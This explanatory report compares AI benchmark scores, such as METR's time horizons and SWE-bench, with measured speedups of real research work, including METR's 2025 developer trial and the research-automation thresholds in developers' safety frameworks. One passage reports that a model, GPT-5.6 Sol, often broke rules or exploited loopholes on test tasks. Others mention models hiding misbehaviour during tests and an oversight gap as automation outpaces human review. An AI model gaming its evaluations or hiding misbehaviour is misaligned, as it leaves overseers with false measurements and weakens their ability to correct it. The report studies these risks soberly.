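# AI benchmark scores and measured speedups of AI research

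## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

AI developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks now consist of programming problems or small research projects, partly because developers want models that can help them build better AI. Other evidence comes from that work itself. Researchers have timed people with and without AI, companies have surveyed their staff and measured how much code they produce, and analysts have estimated how quickly each new model improves on the last. Benchmark scores have risen steeply for several years, but the speedups measured in real work have often been smaller than the scores would suggest, and some measurements have found that AI slowed people down.

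In the first half of 2025, while scores on coding benchmarks were climbing, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) ran a randomized trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after about eleven weeks of work with internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that AI itself explained much of the change, as the news site KSL reported.

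The two results are compatible. They are more than a year apart, and the models changed in between. One result is about the hours a developer spends on a task and the other is about how much a company improves its models over a year, so a gain in one may not lead to a gain in the other.

### Four links between a score and a danger

A high benchmark score matters for public safety if it leads to faster work, then to more research, and then to models that improve faster than people can manage. Each of these steps is measured in a different way.

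| Link | What researchers measure | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| A model solves test tasks | Success on a benchmark, or the length of task the model can complete | Percentage solved, or hours of skilled human work |
| A person works faster | Time for a piece of work with AI and without it | Uplift, a ratio of times |
| An organisation produces more research | Useful results per month, usually through stand-ins such as code output or staff estimates | No agreed unit |
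| Successive models improve faster | Capability gained per year over several model generations | Acceleration, a ratio of rates |

Benchmark tasks come with a clear statement, a prepared computing environment and a scorer, whereas at work somebody has to explain the task to the model, check its output and fit it into a larger project. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives this extra work as a reason why rapidly rising benchmark scores may not bring equal gains in productivity. The paper adds that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue.

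Those other parts also limit what a faster programmer does for a research organisation. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the eightfold figure as almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain. If a researcher spends half the week on code, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast while everything else stays the same, the week's work takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of a week, and the researcher is 1.8 times as fast overall. This calculation is only a first approximation, because people shift their effort towards tasks that have become faster. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, built several economic models of the same figure, and all of them put the gain from coding agents above a factor of two. He assumed that the quality and verbosity of the code were unchanged,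 and he noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

More research does not necessarily produce proportionally better models. Experiments compete for computing power, and new ideas may yield less than earlier ones did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, states in a footnote that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Models can also improve faster because a company has bought more chips or hired more people, with AI contributing little. A speedup in model improvement therefore needs to be explained before it counts as evidence that AI is automating research.

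### Uplift and acceleration

Uplift is the factor by which work goes faster:

uplift = time without AI ÷ time with AI

An uplift above 1 means that AI speeds people up, and an uplift below 1 means that it slows them down. Most misreadings come from percentages of time. The developers in METR's 2025 trial took 19% more time, so their uplift was 1/1.19 = 0.84, and they worked 16% more slowly, not 19%. Someone who needs 20% less time has an uplift of 1/0.80 = 1.25 and does 25% more work in the same hours. The gap between the percentage change in time and the percentage change in speed grows with the size of the effect. Saving 80% of the time gives an uplift of 5, and saving 90% gives an uplift of 10.

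An uplift figure means little unless we know which work it covers. A programmer may write one function four times as fast and hardly notice a difference over the month. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a strict definition for the whole job, called "serial labor acceleration". A factor of 4 means that the company would be equally happy with its present situation or with technical staff who had no AI but worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Few people who say AI has made them "four times as productive" probably mean this. The baseline also matters, because a speedup measured against working with no AI is larger than one measured against using last year's model.

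Acceleration concerns models rather than people:

acceleration = present pace of capability progress ÷ pace in a reference period

The pace is the capability gained divided by the time it took. If a laboratory's models used to gain 10 points a year on an index and now gain 19, its acceleration is 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes that figure as METR's central estimate for Anthropic since October 2025, measured on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. An acceleration of 2 means that progress that used to take two years now takes one. A steady value of 2 therefore describes a constant pace, twice the old one, although in everyday speech "acceleration" suggests a speed that keeps rising.

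Doubling the pace of progress squares the yearly multiple. In an example from Anthropic's policy, a developer in a normal year uses 3 times as much computing power and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, an effective increase of 9 times. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, so the increase for that year is 9 × 9 = 81-fold rather than 18-fold.

None of this arithmetic shows what caused an acceleration. To find AI's share of it, researchers have to compare the laboratory's present pace with the pace it would have reached by now without AI. They can't observe the second pace, so they have to reconstruct it from data on computing power, staff and methods.

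### Why a faster pace could be dangerous

The central worry is a feedback loop in which better models do more of the research, and that research produces still better models at an increasing pace. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that many years of progress at the current rate could happen in months. Chan and colleagues think at least some speedup is plausible but call the evidence for the more extreme scenarios limited. They say a shortage of computing power is one thing that could dampen the speedup.

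Faster AI progress is a problem because the activities that keep AI safe may not speed up too. Anthropic's policy, for example, commits it to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If its models improve twice as fast, they change as much between two reports as they used to in six to twelve months. Legislation and the retraining of displaced workers take even longer. Safety research may also lag because, according to Chan and colleagues, its results are harder to measure than gains in capability, especially if a model hides its misbehaviour during tests. Models could then gain dangerous abilities, including helping with weapons of mass destruction, before the safeguards against them are ready.

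Automation can also weaken control over the research itself. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automated researchers widen this gap by producing more code, experiments and decisions than people can review. A company with fewer human researchers also has fewer people to do the reviewing, and those who remain may lose the close knowledge of the systems that lets them notice errors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors in its stock-market filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work.

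The effect could also be the opposite. AI that takes over routine work gives researchers more time for review. AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor) leave detailed logs and can be monitored continuously in a way that human employees would not accept. Chan and colleagues list these possibilities alongside the dangers and do not claim to know which will prevail. They also note that a company may use the time it saves for more capabilities research.

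Outsiders need to know the pace of AI research, but most of the evidence is inside the companies. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains is how much AI accelerates AI research. They expect individual laboratories to be reluctant to share such figures because of competition and fear of regulation.

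### The developers' thresholds

Several developers' safety frameworks call for stronger precautions when research automation reaches a set threshold. These thresholds apply to different steps in the chain from benchmark scores to faster AI research.

The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. This criterion concerns the third link, an organisation's research output, when a model has replaced the researchers.

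The alternative is "dramatic acceleration", which concerns the fourth link, the improvement of successive models. To meet this criterion, Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. It compares that rate with two others: the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and the fastest it has observed without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automating research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. Finally, the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

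Anthropic had to clarify this wording. Version 3.0 (February 2026) described AI that would compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explained in its changelog that some readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Since version 3.1 (April 2026), the text has stated explicitly that the rate of progress must double. A laboratory could therefore measure an uplift of 2 or much more for every researcher it employs and still fall short of the threshold.

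The word "expect" also matters. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Zinner notes, the company had published a document judging, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold. Under the policy, a model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must then obtain an outside review of any risk report on that model from which it has cut important information. For this stage, the company also plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious conduct by people or models.

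OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets two levels. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024 (the second link, the speed of a person's work). It reaches "Critical" if it is an AI research scientist of superhuman ability (the third link) or if it leads to a generation's worth of model improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months (the fourth). Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) has one level for AI whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate (the fourth link) and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost (the third). Both companies revise these documents, so later versions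 may differ.

Finishing in one fifth of the time is a fivefold speedup. A laboratory that had tripled its pace since 2024 would be past Anthropic's threshold, provided that automation plausibly explained the change, but well short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold.

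## How far have scores on coding and research tasks risen?

The first link, a model's success on test tasks, has the longest record. Developers were comparing models on programming problems well before anyone tried to measure how much AI speeds up research. Scores have since risen so far that several of the tests are no longer useful for distinguishing between strong models.

### Repairing real software

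SWE-bench, which a group at Princeton University introduced in 2023, is the best-known coding benchmark for agents. Its tasks come from the history of open-source Python projects. For each task, the agent gets a project's code from just before a past fix and the issue, a written report of the fault. The agent searches the files, works out the cause and changes the code. The benchmark then runs the project's tests, including some the agent has not seen that the developers added or changed with their own fix. Most of the tests passed before the fix and must still pass, while the rest failed and must now pass, so an agent gets no credit for a fix that breaks something else. The score is the percentage of issues for which every test passes.

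The original SWE-bench had 2,294 issues, and Claude 2, the best model in the first experiments, solved about 2% of them. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues that human programmers had checked for clear wording and fair tests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on this subset.

Such scores can be too high because the original repairs are public and a model may have seen them during training. The hidden tests can also be too narrow and reject a working repair that differs from the developers' own, which makes scores too low. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in 2026, found both faults and stopped using it. After a further audit, it also stopped using SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of the same kind. When faulty tests cause some of the remaining failures, a few more percentage points are weak evidence of a model's ability.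 A project might also reject code that passes a sound test.

### Research problems against the clock

METR built RE-Bench (2024) to test work closer to a research engineer's. It has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as speeding up a program that runs on graphics chips, or using small training runs to predict which settings would suit a larger one. Each problem starts from a simple solution, and the score depends on how much the agent improves it: 0 for no improvement, 1 for matching a strong solution that an expert prepared in advance, and more than 1 for beating it.

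METR also had 61 human experts make 71 eight-hour attempts at these problems. With two hours each, the best agents of late 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours each, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours each, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Those models are now two years old, but the experiment is still a useful warning about short tests, because a two-hour comparison alone would have suggested that AI had already overtaken research engineers.

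### From success rates to hours

SWE-bench percentages and RE-Bench scores have no common unit. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed one, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

To calculate it, METR first times people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks. The original collection had 170, made up of RE-Bench problems, 66 short new tasks and a set of software tasks called HCAST. METR then runs a model on the same tasks and records its successes and failures. The last step, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carries out separately for each agent, is to fit a logistic curve. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

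chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half for any k. METR fits the curve to the logarithm of task length, so going from 5 to 10 minutes counts as much as going from 5 to 10 hours.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about one eleventh as long. The odds of success fall from four to one at 27 minutes to even at 289 minutes, or by about a third with each doubling of task length. If the same curve held for shorter tasks, a user who wanted 95% reliability would have to keep tasks under two minutes.

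A horizon of five hours means that the model fails half the time on tasks that would take a person five hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for five hours, or that anyone can safely leave it alone for that long.

### The rise since 2025

METR's estimates climbed quickly through 2025 and early 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports estimates of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The next Anthropic model that METR measured, Claude Mythos Preview, reached roughly 16 hours, though METR cautioned that measurements at this level are noisy (Faster, Please!, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*).

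| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | Lee |
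| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | roughly 16 hours | Faster, Please! |

METR changed its tasks in January 2026 and the table mixes both versions of the test, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. But the estimate grew about nineteenfold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, in little more than a year, and the change in tasks can't explain a rise that large.

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. After the January update, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated a doubling time of about three and a half months. At that rate the horizon would grow roughly tenfold in a year, compared with roughly threefold at the earlier rate. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been raising the share of computing power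 used for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and they can't keep raising that share once it is already large.

The 80% horizon has risen as well. Naam puts it at 4 hours for Mythos Preview in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about nine times the figure for Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is therefore only about four times its 80% horizon, compared with eleven times for Opus 4.5. If both figures are right, the newer model improved even more in reliability than in the length of the tasks it can complete half the time. But the 16-hour figure for its 50% horizon is at the edge of what METR's tasks could measure, and the gap would be wider if the true value were well above 16 hours.

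### Why the measurements fail at the top

To place a model on the curve, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, but strong models fail few tasks. In January METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. It also found that the measured trend depends on the mix of tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained that most of its original tasks took eight hours or less, so it needed much longer ones.

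Timing humans on long tasks is expensive because it means paying a specialist for days of work on each task, and one person's time is a poor guide to how long the task usually takes. Benchmarks with longer tasks therefore cost more and yield fewer data points.

METR's error margins have widened because it has too few long tasks. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of less than five. For Claude Opus 4.6, three months later, the range was 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13. Lee quotes David Rein, a METR researcher, as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent speedup of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

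Cheating made measurement even harder. In mid-2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks, and the model broke rules or exploited loopholes more often than any public model METR had evaluated. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting them as successes raised the figure to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Excluding these attempts would have removed data on some of the most informative tasks and made the estimate too uncertain to use.

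The two results differ by a factor of about 24, although the model's behaviour was the same. Only a few long tasks determine the upper part of the curve, so scoring them differently moves the 50% point a lot. The 270-hour figure is also far longer than any of the tasks, the longest of which take a person about a day. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. The lower figure could also be an underestimate, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

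Some analysts have tried to work around the ceiling by calculating a horizon from capability indices. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's AECI to estimate that the strongest available models have a horizon of 30 to 40 hours. This method assumes that the past relationship between the index and the horizon still holds at lengths where METR has hardly any measurements to check it.

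### Tasks without a ceiling

Optimisation problems are another way to test strong models, because a program can usually be made faster. Anthropic gives its models the code that trains a small language model and asks them to make it run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

These numbers measure how much faster a program runs, which depends on how slow the original code was. Code that somebody can make 52 times faster was very inefficient. Researchers at a leading laboratory mostly work on code that their colleagues have already improved, where gains are much harder to find.

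The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of quality in the shortest time on standard hardware. METR (2026) counted 77 records set by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. An AI agent that enters now has to improve on two years of other people's work.

METR ran that experiment with six models and published the results in July 2026. Each agent started from record number 78 and could spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and its own operating costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports small gains at best. The apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster.

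For comparison, METR estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% of speedup, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. If people could keep up this rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%, well over twice the best agent's result. METR calls the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement the "expenditure horizon". Below that budget, the agent achieves more than the human. The estimated horizons for the six models ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain because it came from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's guesses about the effort behind each record.

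The results also depend heavily on the choice of task. Anthropic's models gained a factor of dozens on training code with plenty of room for improvement, while one of the company's models gained 1.5% on code that skilled people had already improved. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and programs, but the difference is too large to ignore.

Newer models may do better on the contest. For *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the company Prime Intellect ran 153 attempts with 18 models on a related speedrun that concerns only the optimiser, the part of the training code that adjusts the model after each step. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap that the company used as its measure, compared with 53.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 39.4% for Opus 4.8. Each figure is the best of several attempts, so it shows what the model can reach with some luck rather than what it usually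 achieves. METR included a constrained version of the speedrun among the tasks it gave Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

Successes in the open contest are harder to interpret than the controlled runs. People have submitted improvements found with AI help, but METR (2026) warned that it is difficult to judge how much the AI contributed relative to the humans. People also report successes more readily than failures.

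### Do the tasks resemble the work?

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the time horizon on more basic grounds than a lack of long tasks, arguing that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace skilled workers. He objects first to the tasks. A computer scores all of them, which favours problems with clear answers. None requires the model to work with or against other agents, and few require it to economise on a limited resource or penalise it for a single mistake.

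Witkin is more concerned about the human timings that make up METR's entire scale, because he considers the people timed an exceedingly small and biased sample of the researchers' own peers. He also estimates that models may have seen relevant material in training for almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks, and that the training data contains solutions to about a third. If models reproduce some answers from training and have to work out others, it is hard to tell whether a rising success rate reflects growing ability.

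Witkin takes his first objection largely from METR's own paper, which lists five systematic differences between the test tasks and real ones. The paper does not settle how much these differences matter.

His point about the human sample casts more doubt on the length of the horizon than on its growth. If METR's testers took three times as long as typical professionals would have, a 12-hour horizon would really be a 4-hour one, but every earlier figure would shrink by the same factor and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error varied with task length. That could well happen, because METR estimated most of the longest times instead of measuring them.

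A separate set of machine-learning problems suggests that the rapid growth isn't peculiar to METR's tasks or testers. *WeirdML time horizons* found a doubling time of 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026, with a range of 3.8 to 5.8, which is close to METR's recent rate. But Claude Opus 4.6 has a much longer horizon on WeirdML (about 38 hours) than on METR's tasks (12 hours). The study is also weak evidence on human time, because the author could not afford to pay people to do the problems and instead asked language models to estimate how long a typical researcher would take.

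Figures from real research are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents completed tasks from its own research without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, agents still failed slightly more than half the time on the two-to-four-hour tasks, although in the spring METR had put an earlier model's 50% horizon at roughly 16 hours.

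At 80% success, Naam puts the horizon for real tasks at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The corresponding horizons predicted from METR's trend and Epoch AI's index are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR's hours are those of a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who already knows the code may need only a tenth as long. The same job might count as ten hours on METR's scale and one hour on OpenAI's. Naam accepts this but notes that a factor of ten does not explain the whole gap. He also argues that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

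### METR's update of November 2026

METR published new evaluations on 20 November 2026 that addressed several of these problems. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on abilities that matter for automating AI research, and concluded that these abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. They added tasks that are more open-ended than those in the original collection, and others that would take people far longer. They also published robustness checks, diagnostics of the time-horizon calculation and an account of how they estimated task difficulty.

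The exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a Newsroom America article citing MIT Technology Review, reported that models did poorly on two open-ended tasks. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is METR's own line of work. Its researchers scored the proposals and considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

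Both tasks require judging quality where no test can settle the answer. Deciding which experiment is worth running, a large part of a senior researcher's job, is a similar problem. The weakness also fits how developers train their models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded, as it can in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

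Most benchmarks rely on automatic scoring for the same reason, so they test models on the kind of work that training improves most. Their scores will tend to rise faster than models' ability in the rest of research. How much faster is uncertain, because METR's evidence on judgement comes from a few tasks and depends partly on the scorers' taste. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that the models fell short, but he said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

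## What have randomized trials of AI-assisted work found?

Benchmark scores measure a model working alone, so they don't show whether people work faster with it. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is an unreliable way to find out, because early users may already have been faster programmers, and most people use AI for the tasks where they expect it to help. A randomized trial removes these distortions by randomly assigning who may use AI, or on which tasks.

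### The Copilot trial of 2022

In May and June 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to write a toy web server in JavaScript (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). They randomly assigned 45 to use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, and 50 to work without it. The server had to read a request as text and return the correct response. Participants finished when their program passed 12 automatic tests, which they could see from the start. In each group, 35 people finished.

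Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it. That is 55.8% less time, or an uplift of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 21% to 89% less time. The estimated effect was therefore large, but its size was very uncertain. Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more.

Participants who used Copilot guessed that it had raised their productivity by about 35%, well below the measured gain. The group without Copilot watched a one-minute video and gave the same average guess for how much it would have raised theirs. The users may therefore have based their guesses more on a general impression of the product than on their own experience with it.

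The task was much like a benchmark problem. It was small and self-contained, came with a full description and a scorer, and resembled a lot of code on the internet. Participants didn't have to understand an existing project first. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which makes Copilot.

Later studies took place in real workplaces but usually counted output, such as lines of code or submitted changes. AI can raise these counts without increasing useful work, because it may write longer code to do the same thing or lead people to split one change into several.

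### METR's trial of early 2025

METR wanted to study real work using a measure that AI could not inflate. Between February and June 2025, it timed 16 developers on 246 tasks from large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). On average, the developers had worked on their own project for five years and made about 1,500 changes to it. A typical project was ten years old, had more than a million lines of code and set strict standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

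Each developer listed work the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split anything that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on that task. Because the coin flip came last, developers couldn't choose an easier task, or describe it differently, after learning that they would have to work without AI.

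On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models at the time. Cursor Pro is a code editor with a chat and an agent that can search and edit files and run commands. On the other tasks, developers could use a search engine but no generative AI, including autocomplete for single lines of code. They usually recorded their screens. After finishing, they submitted the code for review, normally by another developer, and made the changes the reviewer requested. They then reported how many hours they had spent before and after the review.

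The result was a percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative S means that AI saved time, and a positive S means that it cost time. METR did not simply divide the two averages, because the coin flips had happened to give slightly harder tasks to the AI side. It used a regression, which in outline has this form:

log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast) + noise

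Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and the forecast is the developer's own estimate of how long the task would take without AI. The term with c accounts for the difficulty of the task, and b measures the effect of AI on tasks of equal difficulty. The percentage change in time is roughly e^b − 1. Tasks took 34% longer with AI in the raw averages and 19% longer in the regression.

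The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, which corresponds to an uplift between 0.98 and 0.72. Because the lower end is close to zero, the trial is only moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but it is much stronger evidence that AI did not save them a fifth or a quarter of their time. When each group of tasks is ranked from quickest to slowest, the AI-allowed tasks took longer than the AI-disallowed tasks at nearly every point in the ranking, so a few very slow tasks do not explain the result.

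### The gap between belief and measurement

METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to forecast the result. It first described the study's design and projects to them in detail, and it offered them money for accuracy. The developers gave forecasts before each task and an overall estimate at the end of the study.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 1.64 |
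| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84 |

A developer who needed an hour for a task without AI would thus have taken about 71 minutes with AI, but believed it took 48. After months of working with the tools, the developers had barely changed their opinion.

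They could generally tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the hours they later reported (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). But they were wrong about how AI would affect the time tasks took.

The screen recordings suggest how such a mistake could arise. Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing at intervals of about ten seconds and analysed 84 hours of video from 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share instructing the AI, waiting for it and reading its output. Their screens were also idle somewhat more often. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may have led them to think the work took less time, although the trial did not test this directly.

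The mistake matters beyond this group of programmers because some estimates of uplift inside AI laboratories come from asking staff how much faster they work.

### What METR thinks caused the slowdown

Developers lost time when they were allowed to use AI, even though anyone who noticed a slowdown could have stopped using it. Becker and colleagues therefore looked for flaws in the trial and for reasons why developers kept using a tool that slowed them down. They examined 21 possible factors, found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown and that six did not, and could not tell whether the other ten did.

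Four of the five factors explain why AI helped developers so little, and the fifth, over-optimism, explains why they kept using it instead of going back to working by hand.

The developers knew their projects extremely well. AI slowed them more on tasks where they rated their experience as high and on tasks they could do without consulting documentation. They reported that AI helped with unfamiliar tasks. One developer who was using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time thought that AI had saved three hours.

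AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and they often spent time reading and testing a suggestion before rejecting it. Even accepted code needed work. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time on tasks with AI.

Two further causes relate to the projects themselves. Developers reported that AI did worse in large, complicated code, where it sometimes made unwanted edits in distant files. It also lacked unwritten knowledge that a developer may have, such as that an odd-looking line has to stay because old data depends on it.

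The evidence for these causes is weaker than the evidence for the slowdown. All of the projects were large and mature, so METR could not compare them with small, new ones and had to rely on what developers said and on earlier trials with simpler projects. It could compare familiar and unfamiliar tasks, but only in the second half of the study, after it began collecting familiarity ratings. METR warns that it did not have enough data for firm conclusions about subgroups.

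The ten undecided factors include several reasons why the trial might not reflect ordinary work.

| Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Developers overused AI because they knew they were in a study | Several said so. Those who used AI as they normally would slowed down less, but METR does not consider the pattern clear |
| The tasks were unusual | Developers called them standard but shorter than average. The trial left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs |
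| AI led developers to do more than the task required | They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour with AI, but those who noticed their tasks growing slowed down less |
| The order of the tasks distorted the result | Developers chose the order after the coin flips |
| Heavy users of AI stayed away | They may have been less willing to take part |
| Developers traded speed for ease | Some found AI less tiring, and many kept using Cursor |
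| First versions were worse with AI | Quality looked similar, and the time spent after review differed little |
| Developers used AI badly | Those with earlier Cursor experience slowed down about as much, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours |
| Waiting for AI cost time | Waiting took about 4% of the time, and developers disagreed on whether it mattered |
| Better prompting or more computation per task would have helped | Cursor drew few tokens (the chunks of text that a model produces) from the models, and developers left other methods untried |

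METR found evidence against the remaining six. Developers who used comparable editors with and without AI still slowed down by 24%, so an unfamiliar editor does not explain the slowdown. Cheating was rare, with three cases in 54 recordings. Developers left AI unused in about 16% of the recorded tasks that allowed it, but this would normally pull the result towards zero rather than create a slowdown. Unfinished tasks and the choice of time measure and statistical method made little difference. The models were not out of date, as developers mostly used the best ones available.

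### How far the result reaches

The sample of 16 developers is small and may not be typical of programmers, although the 246 tasks make the estimate for these developers more precise. Becker and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results don't show that AI fails to help most programmers, that it would fail to help these programmers in a year, or that nobody could use the same tools better. They also estimate that some of the 16 did become faster.

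A more specific objection is that only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, though almost all had used a chatbot. METR gave them training, and their results stayed flat over the first 30 to 50 hours, so a few more days of practice are unlikely to have turned the slowdown into a speedup. These results don't show how someone with a thousand hours of practice would perform, and METR considers it plausible that such a person would benefit.

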